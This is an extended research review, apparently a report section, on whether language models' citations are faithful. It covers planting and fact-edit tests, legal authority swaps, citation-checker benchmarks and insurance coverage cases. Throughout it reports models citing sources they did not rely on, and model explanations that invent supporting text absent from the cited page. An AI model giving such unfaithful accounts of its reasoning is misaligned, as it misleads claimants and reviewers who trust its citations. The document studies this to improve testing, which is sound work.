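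Models might report their use of policy clauses more reliably than their use of users' hints. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on examples labeled by this removal test, which raised the models' average accuracy across influential and non-influential cases to between 85% and 90%. Guessing would score 50%, and no frontier model scored above 66%. For now, a model's statement that it relied on X1 is weak evidence that it did.

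### Planting an answer's words in another document

In December 2024, Wallat and colleagues published an early test of whether citations reflect the documents a model used. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model answered real users' questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again.

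Adding a stray phrase to a passage adds no evidence, so the model should not change its citation. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant to the question but not cited in the first answer, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

The paper's abstract says that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness, which is easy to misread. The figure is the share of doctored passages that the model cited, and ordinary passages don't have the answer's words pasted onto them. It also excludes cases in which the original phrase did not reappear in the second answer, leaving 936 of the 1,344 cases for random passages. Even when the model moved its citation to a doctored passage, it may still have used the first passage to reach its answer. The experiment is good evidence that Command R+ often chose citations by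 matching words, but it doesn't measure what share of its ordinary citations were unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found lower rates. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead. When they altered relevant but uncited passages in this way, the same thing happened for 14.0% of cited sentences on the questions that Wallat and colleagues had used, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on questions about web pages.

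Differences in counting explain only part of the gap between 14% and 57%. Khan and Bhuyan kept the cases where the phrase did not reappear. Dropping them would raise 14% to about 23% at most, because the phrase reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers without any planting. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the models, the prompts or how the researchers chose the phrases.

Their main improvement was a control run without the pasted words. The control matters most for passages that the first answer had already cited for another sentence. With the words pasted in, the model cited these passages somewhere in 79% to 90% of its second answers. The control rate was 100%, because the researchers had selected passages that the first answer cited. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, pasting in the words moved between 11% and 20% of them.

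Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge an innocent explanation even for these figures. The cartoon summary did contain the words of the answer once they had been planted there, and the prompt required the model to answer from the passages. It also allowed only one citation per sentence, so the model could not cite both sources.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web questions. If an insurer trains a model to reach correct claims decisions, the model's citations may therefore not become more faithful.

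Qwen2.5-7B is newer than Command R+ but far weaker than current frontier models, which do not seem to have been given a planting test in any published work. The behavior may have a simple cause. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports that van Dort and Heuss found that one 8-billion-parameter model produced citations by shallow rules of thumb, in parallel with the answer. If larger models do the same, better reasoning about the answer may not lead to better citations.

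### Changing a fact in the source

Planting tests whether a citation changes when it shouldn't. Abbas and colleagues instead altered the source text to see whether the model's answer would change. Suppose the retrieved passages date an event to 1982, and the model answers "1982" with a citation. The researchers change 1982 to a false year throughout the passages and ask again. If the model gives the false year, it used the passages, and if it repeats 1982, it answered from memory.

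In the main test, on 800 factual questions, 1.2% of the smallest Qwen2.5 model's answers came from memory, compared with 13.3% for the largest (14 billion parameters) and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached a citation to 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about the same rate as for their other answers. Larger models may have relied on memory more often because they know more facts. Nobody has run this test on a frontier model.

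The researchers also tested whether entailment classifiers could pick out the answers given from memory, and the classifiers did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer, so a check for support will always pass. That explanation would fit ordinary documents, but in this test the edit had removed the model's answer from every passage, so the cited passage conflicted with the answer and a careful reader could have noticed. The result is probably better evidence that these classifiers handle numbers badly.

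The researchers at first changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could still read the original year in the heading. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. An insurance policy may likewise repeat E1's 14-day limit on a summary page or in an endorsement. If a tester changes the limit but misses one of these copies, the model may read the old limit there, and the tester could wrongly conclude that it answered from memory.

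The 14-billion-parameter model also answered from memory more often when the edit was larger. It did so 8.5% of the time when the false year was 2 to 5 years off, and 17.6% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years off. An absurd edit therefore makes a model look less dependent on its sources than a believable one does.

In about a quarter of the 14-billion-parameter model's results, the model reported the false year but also gave the true one and objected that the source seemed wrong. The researchers' program looked for one year or the other, so it originally discarded these answers as undecided. A scoring rule should credit such answers, because they show that the model read the source closely.

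Finally, a model that can produce an answer without a passage can still rely on the passage when given one. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the answers, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of those. So a model's ability to guess that household policies usually cover hidden leaks does not mean it ignored X1.

### Swapping the legal authority

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, brought this kind of experiment to law. They tested seven open-weight models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on four tasks. The prompt told each model to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on and give a verdict. The researchers then replaced the authority with an unrelated one, kept the facts the same and asked again. Each model received 30 cases per comparison. For three of the tasks, half of those cases had "yes" as the correct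 answer to the original question and half had "no". The ranges below cover the models tested on each task (six for the contracts and the court holdings):

| Task | What the researchers changed | Swaps that changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights cases | The article the question asks about | 31.0–58.6% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | The area of law the question asks about | 30.0–76.7% |
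| Non-disclosure agreements from ContractNLI | The obligation the question asks about | 43.3–50.0% |
| US court holdings from CaseHOLD | The name of the cited precedent | 0.0–21.7% |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs. Sadhu and colleagues contrast this with the lower rates in the table and conclude that naming an authority does not reliably show whether the verdict depends on it. Naming was easy because the prompt required it and the models usually just repeated the authority from the question in their opening sentence.

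The contrast is less informative than it looks, because many of the verdicts should not have changed. In the contract task, one question was whether the agreement requires notice when the law compels disclosure, and the other was whether it forbids soliciting the other party's staff. The correct answers differed for only 12 of the 30 agreements, so a model that answered every question correctly would have changed its verdict in 40% of the swaps. Every tested model changed its verdict more often than that.

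On those 12 agreements, the verdict changed in 50.0% to 66.7% of the swaps. The published percentages also let us work out what happened on the rest. Adding up the six models, and leaving out cases where a model gave no usable verdict, gives these totals:

| Correct answers to the two questions | Verdict changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Different | 44 of 69 | 64% |
| The same | 35 of 103 | 34% |

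The models did respond to the question, since their verdicts changed almost twice as often when they should have as when they should not have. But they missed about a third of the necessary changes and also changed their verdicts in about a third of the cases where they should not have.

Ordinary mistakes could produce almost exactly this pattern. Imagine a model that always bases its answers on the agreement but gets a random quarter of them wrong. When the correct answers differ, its two verdicts will differ if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). When the correct answers are the same, its verdicts will differ 37.5% of the time. An error rate of a quarter is realistic, since the models' accuracy on the first question was between 57.7% and 76.7%. The contract results therefore can't distinguish a model that doesn't use the agreement from one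 that uses it but makes mistakes.

The human rights cases are harder to explain this way. Sadhu and colleagues drew a new sample in which the court had found a violation of exactly one of the two articles, so swapping the articles should have changed every verdict. Across five models, between 21.4% and 53.3% of verdicts changed. Qwen3-8B had been right on 88.9% of the cases it answered in the original sample. If it had been that accurate on both articles in the new sample, its verdict would have changed in about 80% of swaps, but it changed in only 48.1%. The model may have been less accurate on the second article, but the researchers don't report its accuracy there. The models also had to recall what each article says, so the task differs from reading an insurance policy.

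#### Noise from rewording

A verdict can also change when nothing relevant has changed, so the researchers reworded the human rights question without changing its meaning. This alone changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, depending on the model. For every model, that was well below the rate for swapping the article, which suggests that much of the response to the swap was real. But because rewording alone can change a verdict, a single changed verdict proves little. The researchers did not run this control on the contracts, so nobody knows how many of the 35 unnecessary changes there were noise.

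A second control replaced the article with an invented one. This changed 10.0% to 51.7% of verdicts, and for two models it had more effect than the real swap. Sadhu and colleagues interpret this as general instability, but a careful model might well have changed its verdict half the time, because half the original cases involved a violation and "no violation" is a sensible answer about an article that does not exist.

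#### Renaming a precedent

In the CaseHOLD benchmark, a model reads an excerpt from an American judgment and picks which of five legal holdings fills a gap in the text. Researchers replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" and changed nothing else. Qwen3-8B never changed its choice, while Llama-3-8B, the most sensitive model, changed its choice 21.7% of the time.

A low rate here is little cause for concern, because the excerpt still describes the legal point and a reader who had never heard of the case could choose the same holding. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) similarly found that invented citations made little difference to the quality of the models' answers. It treats this as a good sign because it suggests that the models were relying on the text and not recalling famous cases. The equivalent edit in the leak policy would be to renumber X1 as X7, which should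 change the citation but not the verdict.

#### What the swap leaves untested

In its contract task, *Cited but Not Consulted* changes the question and never edits the agreement. For the leak policy, this would mean asking whether the policy covers the leak, and then whether it requires payment within 60 days. A model could answer both questions correctly even if X1 had no effect on its first answer.

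The researchers also tried to find out when each model settled on a verdict, using its internal activations after every sentence to estimate which way it was leaning. They found no case in which the verdict had settled before the model named the authority, but the models nearly always named it in the first sentence, which left little chance of finding one. The 70-billion-parameter model had the highest rate on the Supreme Court task but an average one on the human rights cases, so the rate did not depend consistently on model size.

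### Planting flaws in contracts and changing the reasoning

Other researchers have edited contracts for different purposes. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used a language model to insert flaws into contracts from CUAD and ContractNLI, producing more than 7,500 altered versions. The flaws were ambiguity, omission, inconsistent terminology, broken structure and direct contradiction. Each type could conflict with either another part of the contract or outside law, making ten categories.

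The four models had to detect the flaws. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than 90% of the altered CUAD contracts, but it also flagged most of the originals, so its overall accuracy was only 47% to 50%. When the models had to name the law that a flaw violated, none was right more than 14% of the time. The models are now well out of date, so these figures are a poor guide to current performance.

The benchmark does not test dependence, because it does not require models to decide anything under the altered contract. A model could miss the removal of X1 and still correctly deny the claim under the remaining clauses. It could also detect a contradiction between two clauses and then use neither in its decision. But Roy Choudhury and colleagues do show that a program can produce altered contracts in large numbers. Three language-processing researchers reviewed a quarter of the alterations and accepted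 98.58% of those as real contradictions. Only one legal expert took part, to check that the categories were realistic.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) asked models to predict a missing contract clause, then redrafted the contracts so that those favoring the buyer favored the seller, and vice versa. It also tested models with only the contract's title and concluded that their answers then reflected what such contracts generally provide. For one artist's contract with unusual terms, accuracy without the text fell to just above chance. The same probably applies to insurance, where a model can answer well from memory until a policy departs from the standard form.

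*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) alters the legal text supplied with a question to make a wrong answer look right, for instance by changing when a provision takes effect or whom it covers. A model that follows the altered text fails. In a test of whether a model's answer depends on the supplied text, following the altered text would be correct, just as an insurer has to apply the policy the customer bought even if its wording is unusual.

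In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) changed the models' reasoning rather than their sources. They had twelve models fill in a checklist or similar structure before deciding, then edited it and asked for a new decision. In one task, the model marks which steps a chemistry student got right and adds up the score. The correct decision follows mechanically from the completed structure, so each edit has one right answer.

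Models usually did worse after the researchers edited the checklist. On three of the four tasks, the share of decisions that matched the checklist fell by about 20 percentage points on average when they had to match it both before and after the edit. Qwen3-235B, the largest model, dropped from 74% to 16% when predicting a program's output. The model could work out the output from the program itself, so it did not need the edited steps.

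Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected a mistake. This could be a problem for claims handlers who review a model's checklist. If the model wrongly marks the leak as visible and the handler corrects the entry to "hidden", the model may still deny the claim.

The drop nearly disappeared when a model only had to pass the checklist to a program that computed the decision. Somov and colleagues conclude that many of the failures occurred because models had difficulty combining the entries, although larger models seemed to bypass the edited steps on the programming task. An insurance test has to make the same distinction, because a model that still approves the claim after X1 changes may have ignored the clause, or may have read it correctly and combined it badly with E1. The study did not use the models' extended reasoning modes or include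 any legal tasks.

The closest legal study is Jambula's *FACET* (2026), though, like *InsClaimBench*, it changes the facts and not the law. As Sadhu and colleagues describe it, *FACET* alters the facts of American injury cases and checks whether a model updates the factors it credits for its conclusion. Models did so for moderately standard factors but not for the most standard ones. If this is also true of insurance, models would be least responsive on the most familiar clauses, which may include exceptions for hidden leaks because those are fairly common.

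### A clause-editing test on the leak policy

No published study appears to edit an insurance clause while keeping the facts and the question the same. The closest is *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026), which applies the same scenario to different life insurance contracts. In one example, ChatGPT marked nearly every contract as covering the event, apparently because each had a death benefit, while Gemini denied coverage under most of them and often cited generic descriptions such as "term life insurance". Neither model's answers seem to have depended much on the terms that differed between the contracts. Because whole contracts differ in many ways, the comparison cannot show which clause a model missed. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) includes travel and device insurance, but it changes the facts and outcome of an earlier case rather than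 the policy.

The leak policy shows how a direct test could work. Deleting X1 is the simplest edit, but it also makes the policy shorter and removes the words "hidden" and "unknown". A better method is to keep X1 and change what it provides. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), a method for checking summaries, requires an edited fact to have a new meaning, keep the same form and remain plausible in context. For X1, a time limit meets all three conditions:

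| Version of the policy | Correct verdict | Governing clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Covered | C1, E1, X1 |
| X1 reworded with the same meaning | Covered | C1, E1, X1 |
| X1 renumbered as X7 | Covered | C1, E1, X7 |
| New clause N1: the insured may report a hidden leak by telephone | Covered | C1, E1, X1 |
| X1 applies only to leaks of up to 60 days | Covered | C1, E1, X1 |
| X1 applies only to leaks of up to 30 days | Not covered | C1, E1, X1 |

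The most important comparison is between the last two versions, which differ only in the limit. The 42-day leak falls between the two limits, so a model that ignores the limit will give the same verdict both times and be wrong once. Few household policies are likely to contain such a limit, so a model can't easily get both right from memory.

The other versions measure noise. Rewording X1 is the paraphrase control, and N1 is a planting test because it contains the words "hidden leak" but does not affect cover. If a model changed its verdict in 15% of cases after a harmless rewording and in 70% after the limit dropped from 60 days to 30, only the 55-percentage-point difference would be evidence that the verdict depends on X1.

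The tester should run each version several times, as Zhou and colleagues did, so that one unlucky answer doesn't decide the result. It would also help to ask the question once without any policy, because the informative version is the one whose policy contradicts the model's usual answer. That is the 30-day version if the model usually answers "covered", and the 60-day version if it usually answers "not covered".

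Before the test, the tester should add wording to E1 that also excludes damage from the first 13 days of a longer leak. Otherwise "not covered" would be wrong under the Florida court's reading in *Hicks*. When the tester changes a clause, they must also change any summary or endorsement that repeats the changed term.

If a model still answers "covered" under the 30-day limit, the tester should ask it separately whether X1 applies to a 42-day leak. If the model says yes, it has misread or overlooked the limit. If it says no but still answers that the claim is covered, it has understood X1 but failed to combine it with E1. Only the first error suggests that the model may have cited X1 without reading it properly.

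Some models may deny the claim and add that a 30-day limit on hidden leaks is unusual. The denial is correct, and the comment could help a claims handler who suspects a drafting error. An answer that approves the claim on the grounds that the limit is unfair should count as wrong, even if it quotes X1 perfectly.

A convincing result would need far more than one policy. The best result in the contract task, 8 changed verdicts out of 12, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 86%. With 300 independent pairs, the margin would shrink to about 5 points either way. The 573 claims with exceptions in InsLogicBench would be a good starting point, because Liu and colleagues have turned the policies into formal conditions, and a program could recalculate the correct verdict after each edit. Those claims come from only 110 policies, so many will share clauses and provide less evidence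 than independent cases would.

Testers could run the experiment on current commercial models, because it requires only prompts and answers. They should report the results separately for coverage grants, exclusions and exceptions. A model could respond to every change in E1 and still ignore X1. An average across clauses would hide that error, which loses this homeowner the claim.

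## Whether reviewers catch a citation that does not support the answer

A claims handler checking a single answer will probably read the clause the model cited and decide whether it supports the verdict, or ask a second model to decide, rather than edit the policy and run the question again. Researchers have tested second models fairly thoroughly at this task, but on court cases rather than insurance policies. We know much less about how well human readers do it.

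### Wrong pages in the right case

American lawyers cite a case by name and volume, and often add the page that supports their point. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, used this format to plant errors of three difficulty levels in real citations from court opinions and lawyers' briefs:

- Easy: a citation taken from an unrelated document replaces the original one.
- Medium: a citation to another case from earlier in the same document replaces it, so the subject is usually similar. Only the court opinions allowed this.
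- Hard: the case stays the same and only the page number changes.

Each model received a passage with one citation marked, plus the text of the cited page (or the whole case, if the citation gave no page). It had to say whether the source supported the passage and explain why. Verma tested thirteen models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, which makes fourteen configurations. Seven of them scored as follows (in percent):

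| Model | Easy errors caught, opinions | Medium, opinions | Hard, opinions | Hard, briefs | Valid citations flagged, opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 91.6 | 60.6 | 79.6 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5 | 99.6 | 87.5 | 55.5 | 77.0 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6 | 90.2 | 48.5 | 64.0 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 99.8 | 90.3 | 59.8 | 82.0 | 13.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8 | 93.0 | 44.3 | 64.6 | 7.7 |
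| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 36.5 | 54.0 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 82.7 | 11.0 |

The fourteen models caught 93% to 100% of the Easy errors, but only 37% to 61% of the Hard errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower points, which would make a wrong page easier to spot, but did not test this.

The models often accepted a wrong page because it dealt with the same dispute. One passage quoted a court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context", and Verma changed the page number from 364 to 371, which describes the competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway, explaining that the case "explicitly says" a misrepresentation must be considered in context, but that statement is not on page 371. In about two-thirds of the Hard errors that GPT-5 missed, its explanation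 referred to supporting text that wasn't there, so a handler who read the explanation instead of the source would have no reason to doubt it.

A plain text search would have caught many of these errors without a language model. Most of the Hard examples contained a word-for-word quotation. In 92% of the quoted examples where GPT-5's acceptance was counted as an error, the quotation was missing from the page. In the other 8%, the quotation was on the page, so GPT-5 may well have been right to accept the citation.

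Some of the planted errors may therefore not be errors. Three legal analysts checked 23 citations from each collection, and on average they agreed with Verma's labels for 88% of the court opinions and 84% of the briefs. The sample is small, and individual analysts' agreement ranged from 70% to 96%. The analysts could also read the whole cited case, while the models had only the page, so these figures don't measure human performance on the same task. But mislabeled examples can't explain most of the models' failures. If 12% of the altered citations in court opinions were actually sound, and GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning correctly accepted all of them, its catch rate would rise from 60% to 68%.

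### Reasoning, stricter prompts and false alarms

With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 11 percentage points more of the Hard errors in court opinions and 18 points more in briefs, while its false alarms on good citations fell slightly in both. It still missed 40% of the Hard errors in opinions. Bigger or newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning did worse than GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer Hard errors in court opinions than any other model.

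Verma also tried a page-specific prompt, instructing the models to look for any quoted words on the page, to judge that page and not the case in general, and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless the words were there. With this prompt, the share of Hard errors caught rose for every model, by 10 to 28 points in opinions and 7 to 36 points in briefs. GPT-5 gained 14 points on passages that contained a quotation and 11 points on passages that didn't, so the improvement did not come only from finding quotations.

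Every model also flagged more valid citations, by between 1 and 25 points. How much this matters depends on how many of the citations are wrong to begin with. Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 citations, of which 100 point to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on court opinions, the results would be roughly these:

| Model | Prompt | Wrong pages caught, of 100 | Valid citations flagged, of 900 |
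|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 37 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Page-specific | 52 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | Standard | 60 | 118 |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | Page-specific | 73 | 176 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Standard | 59 | 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Page-specific | 78 | 328 |

With the stricter prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 19 more errors but raised about 220 more false alarms, and a busy reviewer would probably stop reading the flags. Verma concludes that the prompt makes models more skeptical but not more selective. That is too harsh on Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 more errors with 9 more false alarms, although it still missed almost half of the errors.

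Verma's models have since been overtaken by GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and others, which may do better.

### The wrong clause in the right policy

When an insurance answer's citation is wrong, the cited clause is usually from the right policy and on a related subject, so Verma's Hard errors are the closest equivalent. If an answer says that the policy covers the six-week leak and cites L1, a checker that matches topics could easily accept the citation, because L1 concerns the payment of losses. It could just as easily accept E1 as the source for a statement about hidden leaks, because the exclusion and its exception are both about seepage.

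Citations to an insurance policy should be easier to check in some ways than citations to a court opinion. A clause usually makes sense on its own, whereas a page of an opinion can begin in the middle of an argument. The checker can also read the whole policy and look for a better clause, which Verma's models could not do when they had only one page. Nobody appears to have run this test on insurance policies, so we don't know how much these differences help.

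A checker with a perfect score on Verma's task could still let through the homeowner's denial that cites E1, because the task tests whether the cited text supports the answer, not whether it is enough to justify it. The checker would need the rest of the policy to find X1.

In a small experiment on sources that limit one another, Verma replaced correct citations with cases that the originally cited case had criticized or found inapplicable. The models caught 68% to 100% of these substitutions, much better than they did with wrong pages, although Verma describes the substitutions as especially challenging. Each set had fewer than 40 examples. False alarms varied widely, with GPT-4o rejecting about three-quarters of the valid citations in these sets and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejecting none.

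### Checkers that look up the source themselves

Verma gave the models the text to check, but in practice a checker may have to find it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested agents, which are models that can search databases, open documents and decide what to do next. They built a set of 1,300 short excerpts to test for five types of error. They took 1,000 of the excerpts from real pre-2022 appeal briefs and altered citations in 500 of them. The other 300 were statements by language models about the main holding of a real case, and only 42 were right.

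The agents caught the following shares of the errors (in percent), and the last row shows how many of their flags were correct:

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100.0 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100.0 | 83.8 | 100.0 |
| Wrong page | 52.8 | 3.6 | 18.9 |
| One or two words of a quotation changed | 95.2 | 71.7 | 78.6 |
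| The case does not say what the excerpt claims | 83.2 | 66.4 | 60.3 |
| *Flags that were correct* | 40.8 | 76.1 | 16.9 |

GPT-5 caught 84.4% of all errors as an agent with search tools and 58.2% without them. But it still missed about one in six misstatements of what a case holds, and Claude Opus 4.8, which raised far fewer false alarms, missed a third. These misstatements are the errors most likely to change a legal result. GPT-5 caught nearly all of the altered quotations, but those kept their original meaning.

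Five of the six agents did worst on wrong pages, although the paper concludes that misstated content is the hardest type to detect. Page numbers are often available only in the paid databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, and about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Missing text can't fully explain the failures on wrong pages, because Verma's models had the page in the prompt and still accepted it. The lack of access also caused false alarms. When the free database CourtListener had no record of a genuine case, Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the citation false 66% of the time and GPT-5 25% of the time. An insurer's checker would have a similar problem if it searched only the main form for a clause that was in an endorsement.

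Many of GPT-5's misses were unrelated to legal understanding. In 37% of the misses, the agent used up its 30 steps before it had checked the citation, often after repeating searches that had already failed. In another 31%, it made an error such as stopping early or returning its answer in the wrong format. The excerpts had a median of two citations each, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. An agent is much less likely to run out of steps on a denial letter that cites three clauses than on a brief of that length.

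The agent also found more than ten small mistakes lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as misspelled case names and wrong page numbers. So these tools are already useful for a first pass, but a clean result does not prove that the sources say what the document claims.

### Whether people open the source

People trust an answer more when it has citations, but few people look at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 members of the public ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, while others saw citations that came from earlier participants' questions.

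Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. They also trusted answers with relevant citations more than answers with random ones. According to the abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the detailed results support this less clearly. The only direct comparison with uncited answers is for random citations that participants checked. Those answers scored 7.55, and answers with no citation scored 7.73, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

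ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and the researchers then searched Google for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations had no influence on the answers. Readers gave these citations extra trust and could not have known from the screen that the answers were written without them.

Participants checked the citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. Checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, but we can't tell whether checking lowered their trust or people who already doubted the answer were more likely to check.

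Other studies have found similarly little checking. In Ouyang and Narechania (2026), *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, twelve undergraduates used nine chatbots and had to judge whether the answers were accurate, but they hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references in every system. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with about 22% hovered over and 12% clicked. Satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most systems. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a much larger study, found that 1% of visits to pages with one of Google's AI summaries led to a click on a source the summary cited. That figure is slightly too low because it counts only the first three links in each summary.

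Few of these people had much to lose from a wrong answer, so the results are better evidence about casual readers than about anyone deciding a claim. A homeowner with a ruined wall would presumably check the citations more carefully, and checking them is part of a claims handler's job.

### Lawyers and claims staff

No published experiment seems to have tested how many lawyers or claims handlers notice when an answer cites a real source that does not support it, so the available evidence is indirect.

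In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomized trial by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), law students did six legal tasks with and without AI tools. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), work done with Vincent, a tool that retrieves legal sources, contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, and fewer than work done with OpenAI's o1-preview. The students evidently did not remove every error that o1-preview introduced. But the trial compared finished work, so it doesn't show how many bad citations they saw and corrected.

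People who have been misled may become more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had come across invented citations said they checked more often. But the students were reporting their own behavior, and people who check more are also more likely to find invented citations. Warnings had mixed effects in a Boston University experiment described by Scientific American. Students who were told that ChatGPT summarizes academic sources badly were more likely to verify its summaries, but a similar warning about mathematics made no significant difference.

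Professionals catch these errors when they read the source. One public defender in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* described asking a research tool whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The tool gave a plausible account of a split among the state's courts and cited a case, but the lawyer read the case and found that it didn't support this account. Others in the study thought misleading summaries were harder to detect than obviously bad citations.

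Opposing lawyers don't always read the source either. Verma describes the California case *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which one side's brief contained invented authorities. The other side's lawyers apparently did not notice until the court demanded an explanation, and the court refused to award them sanctions partly because they had not alerted it. If lawyers with a strong incentive to discredit a brief can miss cases that do not exist, they will probably also miss some real cases that don't support the claims they are cited for.

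Researchers could test this directly and cheaply for insurance by giving claims handlers the leak policy and a draft denial that cites E1, then counting how many find X1. A second group could get the same draft without the citation, to show whether an accurate quotation makes handlers less likely to read on.

### Court filings that misrepresent real sources

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson combined their own research with public trackers and found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, submitted by both lawyers and people representing themselves. Citations of real sources that don't support the point are harder to count because someone has to read the sources, and there seems to be no separate total for them.

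Examples of citations that do not support the claim are easy to find. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a defamation case, a defense lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania decision for the rule that a plaintiff must show the exact words complained of and where they came from. Liu and colleagues report that the decision contains nothing on the subject. In *Harris v. Take-Two*, the plaintiff attributed a quotation to a well-known Supreme Court case that does not contain it. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes a brief in the *Lindell* litigation with nearly thirty defective citations, including misquotations, misattributed holdings and invented cases.

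UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that courts tend to separate plainly fake cases and quotations from "trickier" misstatements of real ones. Lawyers are responsible for both. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* quotes a court opinion, *Farris*, which says attorneys must verify "the citations and propositions" they submit, whatever tools they use. Confirming that each case exists does not verify the proposition it is cited for.

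### Chatbots in insurance disputes

Policyholders already ask chatbots about coverage, though most accounts of this come from lawyers with a commercial interest. Clients of Tamara Bruno, who represents policyholders at the law firm Pillsbury, have put questions to ChatGPT and brought her the answers, according to Pillsbury (2025). She thinks such answers are very hard to evaluate without knowing the subject.

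McGuireWoods, another firm that acts for policyholders, warns that businesses accept a chatbot's "no coverage" answer and give up claims worth pursuing. It recommends hiring a coverage lawyer, a service it sells, and gives no figures on how often this happens. It also argues that models are biased towards denial because they hedge and overlook exceptions. In the insurance benchmarks, however, both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1 wrongly approved claims more often than they wrongly denied them. But those models had the complete policy, and a business owner may paste in the exclusion and leave out the endorsement that overrides it. McGuireWoods is right that such errors would be hard to see. If the homeowner reads E1, believes the chatbot and never files a claim, no adjuster or court will review the answer.

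Lucas (2026), in *Your clients think cyber covers their AI risk*, warns that brokers who use AI to answer clients' questions about cover for AI risks are creating exposure of their own.

Insurers' use of AI has also become a subject of litigation. In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, lawyers at Cohen Ziffer advise policyholders suing an insurer to demand the data used to train its AI. They argue that software designed to optimize payouts could support a claim that the insurer acted in bad faith. This is advice from one side's lawyers, not a court's finding. In a dispute over a citation, a record of the prompt would be more useful than the training data. It would show whether the model had received X1 when it denied the leak claim, and the insurer could rerun the prompt with X1 changed.

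The best-known judicial discussion of language models in an insurance case is Judge Kevin Newsom's concurring opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), an Eleventh Circuit case about whether installing a trampoline counted as "landscaping". The opinion considers whether models could help courts find the ordinary meaning of such words, not whether reviewers catch unsupported citations. Newsom asked several models whether installing the trampoline was landscaping, and attached the prompts. One eventually answered that it was a matter of opinion. Bruno doubts that this helped, and points out that the answers depend on the wording of the prompt and may change over time.

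Newsom was treating the models as something like a dictionary. For that purpose the judge wants an answer from memory, because the model has learned how people use the word and there is no clause for it to cite. A coverage answer that cites X1 is a claim about one particular contract, which the reader can check against the text. Both uses can arise in the same case. If asked whether a leak behind a refrigerator is "hidden", a model might give useful evidence of how people use the word. That evidence wouldn't show whether the homeowner's policy has an exception for hidden leaks or defines "hidden" itself.

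## Systems that turn clauses into rules before deciding

Because reviewers miss many unsupported citations, some researchers have tried having an ordinary program, rather than a language model, decide whether the insurer pays. The language model translates the policy into formal rules and extracts the facts from the claim, and the program then applies the rules to those facts.

### The leak policy as a program

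A model might translate the leak policy like this:

- C1: granted = plumbing ∧ accidental
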